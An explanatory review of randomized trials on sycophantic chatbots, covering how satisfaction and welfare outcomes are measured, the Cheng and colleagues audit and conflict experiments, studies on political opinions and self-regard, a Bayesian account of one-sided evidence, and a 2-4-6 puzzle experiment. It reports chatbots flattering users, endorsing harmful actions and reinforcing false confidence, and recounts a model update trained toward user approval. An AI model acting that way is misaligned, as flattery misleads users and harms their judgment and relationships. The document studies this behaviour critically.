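# When user satisfaction and user welfare diverge in randomized chatbot trials

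## What the trials measure

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people talk through a real conflict with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On average, people with the affirming chatbot had a better opinion of it and were less willing to apologize than those with the disapproving one.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies by training on large amounts of text. People use them for personal advice and emotional support as well as for facts and office work, and the companies that build them judge them partly by how much users like the replies. Randomized trials can test whether the chatbot people like better also leaves them better off. In several trials, users rated one version of a chatbot higher, trusted it more or wanted to return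 to it, but something else that mattered to them got worse or failed to improve. In other trials, this divergence was small or absent. Many of the terms needed to understand these results come from clinical research.

### Two kinds of outcome

A *satisfaction measure* is anything a user reports or does about the chatbot itself. Most are ratings. Cheng and colleagues had participants rate the quality of the replies from 1 to 7, along with how likely they were to come back with similar questions (*reuse intent*). They measured trust with a published questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which separates trust in a system's competence from trust in its integrity. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used scales from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful a chatbot was. *Sycophantic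 AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a choice instead of a rating. After short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots, each of 500 people picked the one to go on talking to.

A *welfare outcome* measures how the user fares, apart from their opinion of the chatbot. When questions have right answers, researchers can use a quiz. In trials about quarrels, they ask how willing the person is to apologize or change their behavior, or they read what the person writes to the other party. Trials that last weeks can use scales from health research. Kirk and colleagues used the WHO-5 for general well-being, the UCLA-8 for loneliness, the PHQ-GAD-4 for depression and anxiety, and the Lubben-6 for social ties.

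On the WHO-5, one such scale, people mark how often over the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their daily life interested them (WHO, 2024). Each of the five items scores 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by four to give a result between 0 and 100. A score below 50 suggests poor well-being and a reason to look further. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, puts the threshold for a clinically relevant change at 10 points. Because the scale covers two weeks, it is of little use for a ten-minute conversation, and single-session experiments have to measure beliefs and intentions instead.

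Satisfaction measures and most welfare outcomes are self-reports that differ in what participants are asked about. Feeling understood by the chatbot is a satisfaction measure, while feeling understood by other people, which Ibrahim and colleagues also recorded, is a welfare outcome. A rating of "helpful" is also a satisfaction measure, since a person can find advice helpful and be worse off for taking it.

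### Three views of welfare

Counting something as a welfare outcome means taking a view of what is good for a person. Philosophers usually sort these views into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Mood ratings, loneliness scales and most of the WHO-5 fit this view directly. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, but none of it is really happening. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to a chatbot that makes people feel they were in the right whether or not they were.

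Desire theories hold that a person does well by getting what they want. In its simplest form, this view threatens the whole inquiry. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and if getting what one chooses makes one better off, a person who picks the flattering chatbot has shown that it is good for her. A common revision counts only what she would want with full information or on reflection. She might not pick that chatbot if she knew what it did to her friendship. The closest measures of such informed desires are considered judgments: later regret, satisfaction with one's relationships, or satisfaction with life as a whole, which the OECD (2025) makes the lead question in its guidelines for official well-being surveys. Intent to reuse a chatbot is also a desire, but people state it before they can know much about the consequences.

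On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if they bring no pleasure and satisfy no desire. Quiz scores, learning and repaired friendships belong in this category. Critics call the view elitist, and some philosophers partly accommodate them by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Official surveys give little help in measuring these goods. The OECD asks whether people find the things they do worthwhile, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as worthwhile.

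Willingness to apologize is hard to classify as a welfare outcome. An apology can be morally right and good for the friend without benefiting the person who makes it, and some people are better off without the friend. Trials that treat repair as a welfare outcome therefore assume that mending a relationship usually benefits the person who mends it. That is plausible on all three views, but a one-session experiment cannot test it.

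### Random assignment and the comparison arm

People who seek out a flattering chatbot may differ from people who do not. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unsettled. Randomized trials avoid these problems by assigning each participant to a group, or *arm*, by chance. The arms start out alike apart from luck, so a later difference too large to be explained by luck comes from the treatment. A comparison arm also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, a meta-analysis of trials of digital therapy, cites an estimate that nearly a third of the improvement in people receiving supportive talk therapy was spontaneous recovery.

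Uneven dropout can make randomized groups less comparable. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the people in their chatbot arms, but dropout did not differ significantly across conditions. Randomization also supports comparisons only between groups that were assigned at random. Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked to a chatbot for a month with people who did so once, but they had recruited the two groups into separate studies, and they decline to call the comparison causal.

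A randomized trial measures the difference in outcomes between the tested condition and a second condition, the *comparison arm*. In chatbot trials, the comparison arm may be a challenging chatbot, a neutral one, the default (the model with no special instructions), or no chatbot at all.

The measured effect of an affirming chatbot depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, 300 people recall a quarrel with a friend and then rate their willingness to apologize from 1 to 7. Before the rating, 100 of them talk to an affirming chatbot, 100 talk to a chatbot that argues the friend's side, and 100 talk to no chatbot. The groups average 4.5, 5.2 and 4.5. The affirming chatbot looks harmful compared with the challenging one, because its group scored 0.7 points lower. But its group scored the same as the group with no chatbot, so the affirming chatbot left people's willingness to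 apologize unchanged and the challenging one raised it. A trial with only the two chatbots could not have distinguished this from a case in which the affirming chatbot made people less willing to apologize.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and acknowledge that they had no neutral arm. Replies they meant as neutral often struck readers as subtly affirming. Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral arm by running each reply through a second step that removed leftover validation, because language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so. Their three-week trial also had an arm in which the chatbot challenged users and an arm with no AI. The no-AI arm lets researchers test whether using a chatbot leaves people worse off, but it has no conversations to rate, so comparing satisfaction requires a second chatbot.

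A chatbot's default version is a misleading baseline for measuring the effect of flattery if it already tends to agree with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same OpenAI model: an objective one, the default, and two that flattered users to different degrees. On one test of agreement with users' stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral, the default agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the most flattering. After discussing policy questions, participants gave the default an average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 and the objective version 3.76. They rated neither flattering version significantly differently from the default. Comparing flattery only with the default would therefore have shown no significant effect on satisfaction, while comparing it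 with the objective version would have shown a difference of about half a point.

Psychotherapy researchers have known about this problem for decades and usually express it in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If two groups average 5.0 and 5.3 on a scale where the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If scores are bell-shaped, an effect that size means a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, uses a measure similar to d and reports a benefit of group therapy of 0.89 against waiting lists and minimal attention, 0.28 against usual care, and −0.12 against other active treatments. Only the 0.89 was statistically significant.

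Chatbots do not always show larger effects against weaker comparisons. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, another meta-analysis, chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.53 compared with self-help books and by 0.19 compared with waiting lists. If the books helped at all, one would expect the opposite. The two figures come from different trials with different chatbots and patients, and no one randomized people between those trials. The best way to compare comparison arms is to include them in the same trial.

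### Reading two effects together

For a randomized comparison, S is the mean of a satisfaction measure in one arm minus its mean in the other, and W is the same difference for a welfare outcome. Both measures are scored so that higher is better. *Divergence* means that S is positive and W is negative, and *partial divergence* means that S is positive and W is about zero. Swapping the arms reverses both signs, so divergence between an affirming and a challenging chatbot can equally well mean that the challenging one helped people but annoyed them. Because both effects are averages, the people who liked the chatbot more need not be the same people who fared worse.

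The effects on satisfaction and welfare have to come from the same comparison, which rules out some results that look like divergence. Naveed and Fain report that their objective version kept its correct answers under pressure more often than the default (81.9% against 59.6%) but got lower ratings. However, the accuracy figures come from automated tests with no participants, so they measure the chatbot's behavior rather than what its users came to believe. The quality of the emails written with the chatbot's help can't serve as the welfare measure either, because other participants wrote them.

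Judging whether W is "about zero" requires a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. Users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, but the effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is good evidence of partial divergence, because the interval allows only a tiny benefit or harm. The estimate for group therapy against other active treatments is −0.12, but its interval runs from −0.74 to 0.49, so "no significant effect" there leaves open a sizable effect in either direction.

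If a trial tests twenty outcomes that the treatment doesn't affect, on average one will appear to show an effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers guard against this with *preregistration*, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that readers can see what changed. They also *correct for multiple outcomes* by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Cheng and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Ibrahim and colleagues used the stricter Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false positive in a family of tests.

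### Sycophancy

Many of these trials mainly vary *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm a user more than the case warrants. Judging what is warranted is easier for factual questions, where agreement can be checked against the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question. It also treats agreement and praise as separate behaviors. Personal conflicts have no answers to check against, so Cheng and colleagues relied on the verdicts of a large online forum. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their sycophantic chatbot to agree with and support the user's views, and picked topics where the user was doing or considering something questionable, so that agreement would often be a mistake.

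*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classes a reply as sycophantic when a cue from the user pulls the model toward the user's side and the reply becomes less sound. Support alone does not qualify, so a chatbot can encourage someone who is unsure of an idea to think it through without being sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in existing research, which they criticized for not examining how people perceive it. Two trials of "sycophantic AI" may therefore have tested rather different chatbots.

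### How ratings reach the model

Satisfaction measures matter beyond the trials because companies use them to train and test chatbots. In *preference-based training*, developers adjust a model to produce responses that people, or a *reward model*, rate higher. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons to predict which response people will prefer, and it can then score far more responses than people could read. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update in April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before a launch, it also gives the new model to a small share of users and looks at their clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.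 Users in that test seemed to like the April update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it within days as too sycophantic.

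## Single-session experiments on personal conflicts

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update for being too sycophantic, but the models that stayed in use also tended to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues measured this tendency in 11 of them, then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people thinking about a quarrel.

### How often chatbots side with the user

The audit covered GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, one model each from Anthropic and Google, and seven models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. Between March and August 2025, the researchers gave them three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, nearly all from Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts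 where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. The third and largest set contained 6,560 sentences in which people mention doing or planning something harmful, such as dodging a landlord for weeks or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the forum posts, the models had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human commenter replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

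For the other two sets, GPT-4o classified each reply as explicit approval of what the user did, explicit disapproval, implicit approval, or neutral. A model's *action endorsement rate* was the share of its explicit replies that approved. The rate for harmful actions averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for the Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's. For the advice queries, it ranged from 77% to 94%, compared with 39% for human answers to the same queries.

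The 51% is hard to interpret by itself. The human rate for those posts is 0% only because the researchers left out every post whose author the readers had cleared. A model that answered at random would side with the author half the time. To tell a bias toward the user from bad judgment, one would also need to know how often the models condemn authors whom the forum cleared. The advice queries are better evidence of a bias, because people and models answered the same questions and could either approve or object.

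Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans" in the audit. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm a user's point of view. On the advice queries, however, the models averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate of 39%. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%. The 49 seems to be a rounded average of the percentage-point gaps for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). If so, it treats the human rate for the harmful actions as zero, although that set had no human answers.

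The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the models' replies. On the advice queries, GPT-4o classed 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 69% of human answers as neutral or only implicitly approving. The researchers dropped these because people could not sort them reliably. Two human checkers agreed on 84% of replies when they used only the two explicit labels, but on 49% when they used all four. When every reply is included, using the counts in Cheng and colleagues' October 2025 preprint, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of replies on average and explicitly disapproved in about 3%. People explicitly approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The models therefore differ from people at least as much in how rarely they disapprove as in how often they approve. The results for harmful actions also look milder when every reply is included. GPT-5's endorsement rate of 57%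 comes from the 502 replies, out of 6,421, in which it took an explicit position, and it explicitly approved in only 4% of all replies.

The human answers were mostly top-voted comments by strangers. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned this choice in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng doubted that highly rated comments and expert answers capture real social life, where people flatter each other too. In their response, Cheng and colleagues granted that no single human baseline fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended strangers as one sensible standard, since many users take AI to be impartial, and noted that judgments by paid online workers led to the same conclusion. They left open how a comparison with friends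 and relatives would turn out.

Meng's objection affects how unusual the models seem compared with people. It matters less for the experiments, because the researchers decided what each participant would read.

### Two experiments with imagined disputes

In the first two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. In each, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a man tells his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a wealthy person gives a cousin's teenage daughter a designer ring and purse, and the girl's mother feels outdone.

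Each participant read one dispute and one reply, which the researchers assigned at random. The affirming reply was GPT-4o's original answer. To make the disapproving one, the researchers had GPT-4o argue the forum commenter's case in the same style. Participants wrote their impressions of the reply and a message to the other person in the dispute. Then they rated, mostly on scales from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and what they thought of the reply and its source. The score for willingness to repair combined three statements: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it would not happen again.

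Each experiment also varied either the tone of the replies or who had supposedly written them. In study 2a (804 people), half of the replies were neutral and machine-like, and half sounded like a close friend. In study 2b (801 people), everyone read machine-like replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written them.

### A live chat about the participant's own conflict

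Study 3 replaced the imagined disputes with real ones. To take part, people had to remember a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as not inviting a sibling to a party or telling a friend's crush that the friend liked him. The researchers screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits, most of them presumably because nothing similar had happened to them. They chose low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, to avoid causing distress and so that participants might still change their minds.

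The final 800 participants each discussed their conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to regard the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathic. Neither could bring up an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it, so the disapproving chatbot could not raise willingness to apologize simply by recommending an apology unprompted. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions as in the other experiments and learned that the researchers had set the chatbot's opinion in advance.

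### What affirmation changed

In all three experiments, people who got affirming replies felt more in the right, were less willing to repair the relationship and thought better of the adviser. The table gives the affirming group's score minus the disapproving group's, in points, with 95% confidence intervals. For study 2a, the figures are for replies in the machine-like tone.

| Outcome | Study 2a: imagined dispute, tone varied | Study 2b: imagined dispute, label varied | Study 3: own conflict, live chat |
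|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
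| Trust in competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

Cheng and colleagues also express these differences as percentages of the disapproving group's average. In the order of the table's columns, the feeling of being in the right was 62%, 43% and 25% higher, and willingness to repair was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. Quality ratings were 9 to 15% higher. The likelihood of returning was 13% higher in both study 2a and the live chat, and the two kinds of trust were 6 to 9% higher.

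According to the preprint's figures, average willingness to repair in the live chat was about 4.7 on the seven-point scale with the disapproving chatbot and 4.2 with the affirming one. Both are slightly above the middle of the scale, so the typical user of the affirming chatbot had not ruled out making amends. The average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.1 with the disapproving chatbot and 5.1 with the affirming one. Judging by the width of the intervals, these effects correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.26 for repair and 0.64 for being in the right, and to about 0.3 for each of the four satisfaction measures. The kind of conflict affected willingness to repair at least as much as the chatbot did. People who had left somebody out rated their willingness 0.67 points higher than people who had meddled in somebody else's business.

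The effect on repair was much larger for imagined disputes (d of roughly 0.6 to 0.9) than for the real conflicts discussed in live chats. People who lived through a quarrel have probably already formed an opinion of it, so the reply may influence them less than it influences someone who has just read a stranger's story and has little else to base an opinion on. The live-chat conflicts were also milder and more ambiguous by design. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but the live-chat figures better indicate what happens when people consult a chatbot about their own lives.

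In their messages to the other person, 75% of people in the disapproving group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the affirming group, whom the reply had just absolved. Cheng and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Messages are closer to behavior than ratings are, but these seem to have been written to fictional people in the imagined disputes. The preprint's instructions were also to explain why one was in the right or in the wrong, which practically invited those who felt in the right to argue.

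One possible reason for the drop in repair is that the affirming chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats, much less often than the disapproving chatbot did. The researchers did not vary this separately, so it remains a plausible guess. An affirming chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt would test it.

### Tone, labels and who is susceptible

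A warm tone made no significant difference to how far people felt in the right or to their willingness to repair, but it did change how affirmation affected their trust. Affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.61 points when replies were machine-like and by almost nothing when they were warm, although warm affirmation lowered willingness to repair at least as much as machine-like affirmation did. In the preprint, affirmation also raised the likelihood of returning more with machine-like replies (0.83 points) than with warm ones (about 0.26). In the published analysis, only the result for integrity remained significant after correction for multiple outcomes.

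Meng, as quoted by Simanaitis, worries that less sycophantic models may seem less empathetic and less usable, and so attract fewer users. If people trust a kind chatbot almost as much when it criticizes them as when it flatters them, disagreement may drive away fewer users than Meng fears. In the live chat, however, users trusted the affirming chatbot more, even though both chatbots had instructions to be empathic. People may accept gentle criticism more easily when the conduct being criticized is not really theirs.

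In study 2b, participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more, and were more likely to return than those who believed that it came from an AI. But the label had no significant effect on how far participants felt in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and affirmation had about the same effect under both labels. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore make them like it less without reducing its influence on their judgment.

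Affirmation had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' concern that people mistake flattery for an impartial opinion. But participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because the reply had persuaded them. In their written reflections, similar shares of participants described the AI as unbiased after affirming replies (7%) and disapproving ones (8%).

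Cheng and colleagues also conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because age, gender, personality and experience with AI made little difference to the effects. In study 2a, affirmation had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had a positive attitude to AI, but this did not recur in the live chat. The conclusion may be correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the average effects, because an experiment large enough to detect an average effect is often too small to detect differences between groups.

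### The missing neutral arm

Without a neutral arm, the experiments cannot show whether affirmation lowered people's willingness to repair or disapproval raised it. The satisfaction results have the same ambiguity, since people may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise. The audit supports Cheng and colleagues' reason for omitting a neutral arm, because its human checkers also had trouble telling neutral replies from implicitly approving ones.

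The researchers also checked that the affirming chatbot resembled real products. When they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, without the special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming chatbot did. The live chat is therefore roughly a test of replacing an ordinary 2025 chatbot with a disapproving one. On average, the change would make users more willing to make amends, but they would like the product less. The experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot leaves people less willing to apologize than they would have been without any advice, because it had no group without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery presented as neutral advice may have this effect.

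The best evidence comparing sycophantic and neutral chatbots comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes Cheng and Lee. Their earlier three-week trial had found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. To test whether this was because the chatbot had turned users against the people they were in conflict with, the team ran a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people and compared the two kinds of chatbot after a single conversation. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

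The result suggests that disapproval may account for a good part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If affirmation alone caused most of the difference, one would expect some sign of it here, since blaming the other person and feeling in the right usually go together. The result is not conclusive, because blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologize, and if users took the neutral chatbot's replies for mild approval, the two groups would have had similar experiences. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, since one of this size with two equal groups will usually detect only a d of 0.17 or more. The effect on repair in the live chat was only 0.26 even against outright disapproval, and an effect half that size could easily go undetected.

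### Whether less apology is a loss

In the live chats, nobody knew how much agreement each case warranted, because the researchers had no independent verdict on the participants' conflicts and had looked for ones where either side could be right. The affirming chatbot took the user's side and the disapproving chatbot took the opposite side, whatever the story. Suppose a woman had a good reason not to invite her sister to a party. If a chatbot persuades her that this was morally unacceptable, she will probably agree more strongly that she should apologize, which raises her score for repair, but it is not obvious that she is better off.

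The forum's verdicts on the imagined disputes are debatable. The researchers chose disputes on which the forum and GPT-4o disagreed, and some could also divide other readers. In one, a woman asks her 16-year-old niece to cook a full dinner and gets angry when the girl refuses, and the girl's mother then tells the woman off. The forum blamed the mother. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population and that their participants, all living in the United States, may not represent other cultures.

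It is also uncertain how well the ratings predict what people go on to do. All three statements about repair are about what a person *should* do, and people often don't do what they think they should. The conflicts in the live chat were in the past, and some participants had presumably apologized already. In an article from Stanford (2026), Cheng worries that people who rely on AI advice will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. Testing that would require following people for months.

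A stronger version of these experiments would add a group with no chatbot and record which participants had apologized a few weeks later. It would also include disputes in which the forum had sided with the person who posted. In those cases the affirming chatbot would give the better advice, and any extra willingness to apologize after talking to the disapproving one would count as a harm.

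## Single-session experiments on beliefs and problem-solving

Unlike quarrels between friends, number puzzles and debugging tasks have correct answers, so researchers can check whether a chatbot brought someone closer to the truth. Political opinions fall in between, because people argue about them with facts, but nobody can show that the resulting opinion is right or wrong.

### Political opinions

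*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, a second with one instructed to validate their views, and a third with one instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, both before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

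According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Cheng and colleagues could not tell how much of their effect came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. In this experiment, the two chatbots shifted attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions, so sycophancy accounts for only about half of the difference in extremity between them.

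The default version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. Iyer takes this to mean that it did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot, but it may have done so to a lesser degree. A chatbot explicitly instructed to validate people moved them by less than three points, and an experiment could easily miss an even smaller effect.

People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) add in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that people rated the sycophantic replies higher and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both were instructed to take a side. Perceived bias matters for any attempt to correct people's beliefs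 by arguing with them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased. Those given the stronger version of this treatment found the chatbot less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20).

These results do not show that the sycophantic chatbots made anyone's beliefs less accurate. Extremity is how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale, and the middle is not the correct answer to whether the government should restrict guns. Someone who learns three true facts that support her position may reasonably become more certain of it, and she may have been too hesitant before. The results count as a divergence between satisfaction and welfare only if one thinks that moderate or less certain opinions are better for people, which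 the experiments cannot establish.

The findings on self-regard come closer to measuring accuracy. After talking to sycophantic chatbots, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about gun control doesn't make people more intelligent, so the higher self-ratings don't reflect a real difference between the randomized groups. If people already overrate themselves, as psychologists usually find, the chatbot made the average self-assessment less accurate.

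The third experiment, with 1,183 people, helps to explain both the opinions and the ratings. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that presented facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. With facts, the sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but without facts the two did not differ. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. If people enjoy being validated but change their opinions because of one-sided facts, a chatbot that validated them while giving balanced facts might keep most of the enjoyment without entrenching their views, though the experiment did not include that combination.

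### Why confidence can grow without knowledge

One-sided evidence can mislead even people who reason well. Batista and Griffiths show this for a *Bayesian* reasoner, someone who gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it in a fixed way when evidence arrives. The reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

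Here, p(h) is the user's probability that hypothesis h is true, and p(d | h) is the probability of seeing evidence d if h is true. The argument has five steps.

1. The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*. She picks each hypothesis as often as she believes it, so someone who is 60% sure of a hypothesis names it 60% of the time.
2. The sycophantic chatbot ignores the world and produces evidence that would be typical if h\* were true. It draws d from p(d | h\*).
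3. Taking all the hypotheses she might have named into account, the chance that she sees d is the sum of p(d | h\*) × p(h\*) over every h\*.
4. She thinks that d comes from the world, so she revises her probability for h to p(d | h) × p(h), divided by the sum of p(d | h′) × p(h′) over every hypothesis h′.
5. To find her average belief afterwards, multiply the result of step 4 by the chance of seeing d from step 3, and add up over all possible d. The chance in step 3 is the same sum as the divisor in step 4, so the two cancel. What remains is p(d | h) × p(h) added up over all d, which is simply p(h).

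On average, then, her belief does not change. An honest chatbot would instead draw its evidence from the world, and over many replies her belief would settle on the hypothesis that best fits the truth.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a new restaurant is good. If it is good, 80% of its reviews are positive, and if it is bad, 20% are. She is 60% sure that it is good, but it is bad. By Bayes' rule, a positive review raises her confidence to 0.48 / 0.56, or 86%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.12 / 0.44, or 27%.

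An honest chatbot picks a real review at random, which will be positive 20% of the time. Her average confidence that the restaurant is good falls to 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 27%, or about 39%, which is closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot makes up a review to suit what she said. She says "good" 60% of the time and "bad" 40% of the time, so the chance of a positive review is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, or 60%, the same as before.

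Individual users' beliefs move away from that average. A user who said "good" mostly sees positive reviews, and after one review her confidence that the restaurant is good rises on average from 60% to 74%. For a user who said "bad", average confidence that it is bad rises from 40% to 61%. If four of the first five reviews match what the user said, the first user becomes 99% sure that the restaurant is good, and the second becomes 98% sure that it is bad. Out of 1,000 such users, about 600 will eventually become nearly certain that it is good and 400 that it is bad, whatever the food is like.

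The result depends most on the user's mistaken belief that the reviews are real. If she knew the chatbot was making them up to please her, she would ignore them. The exact balance in step 5 also depends on users naming each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If everyone in the example always named the hypothesis they thought more likely, average confidence that the restaurant is good would rise to 74% after one review, whether or not it was. Either way, the reviews contain no information about the restaurant.

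### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people who try such puzzles settle on a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by 2", and test it on matching examples, such as 8-10-12. These examples also fit the true rule, so people take them as confirmation.

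In each of three rounds, participants guessed a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and got a new sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version picked sequences that fit the participant's guess, and the disconfirming version picked ones that broke it, such as 2-8-14 for someone who guessed "up by 2". The random version took its sequences from a list prepared in advance. All sequences from these three versions obeyed the true rule. The default and agreeable versions had no instructions about choosing sequences, but the agreeable version enthusiastically praised the participant's thinking.

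| Chatbot version | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given separately |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

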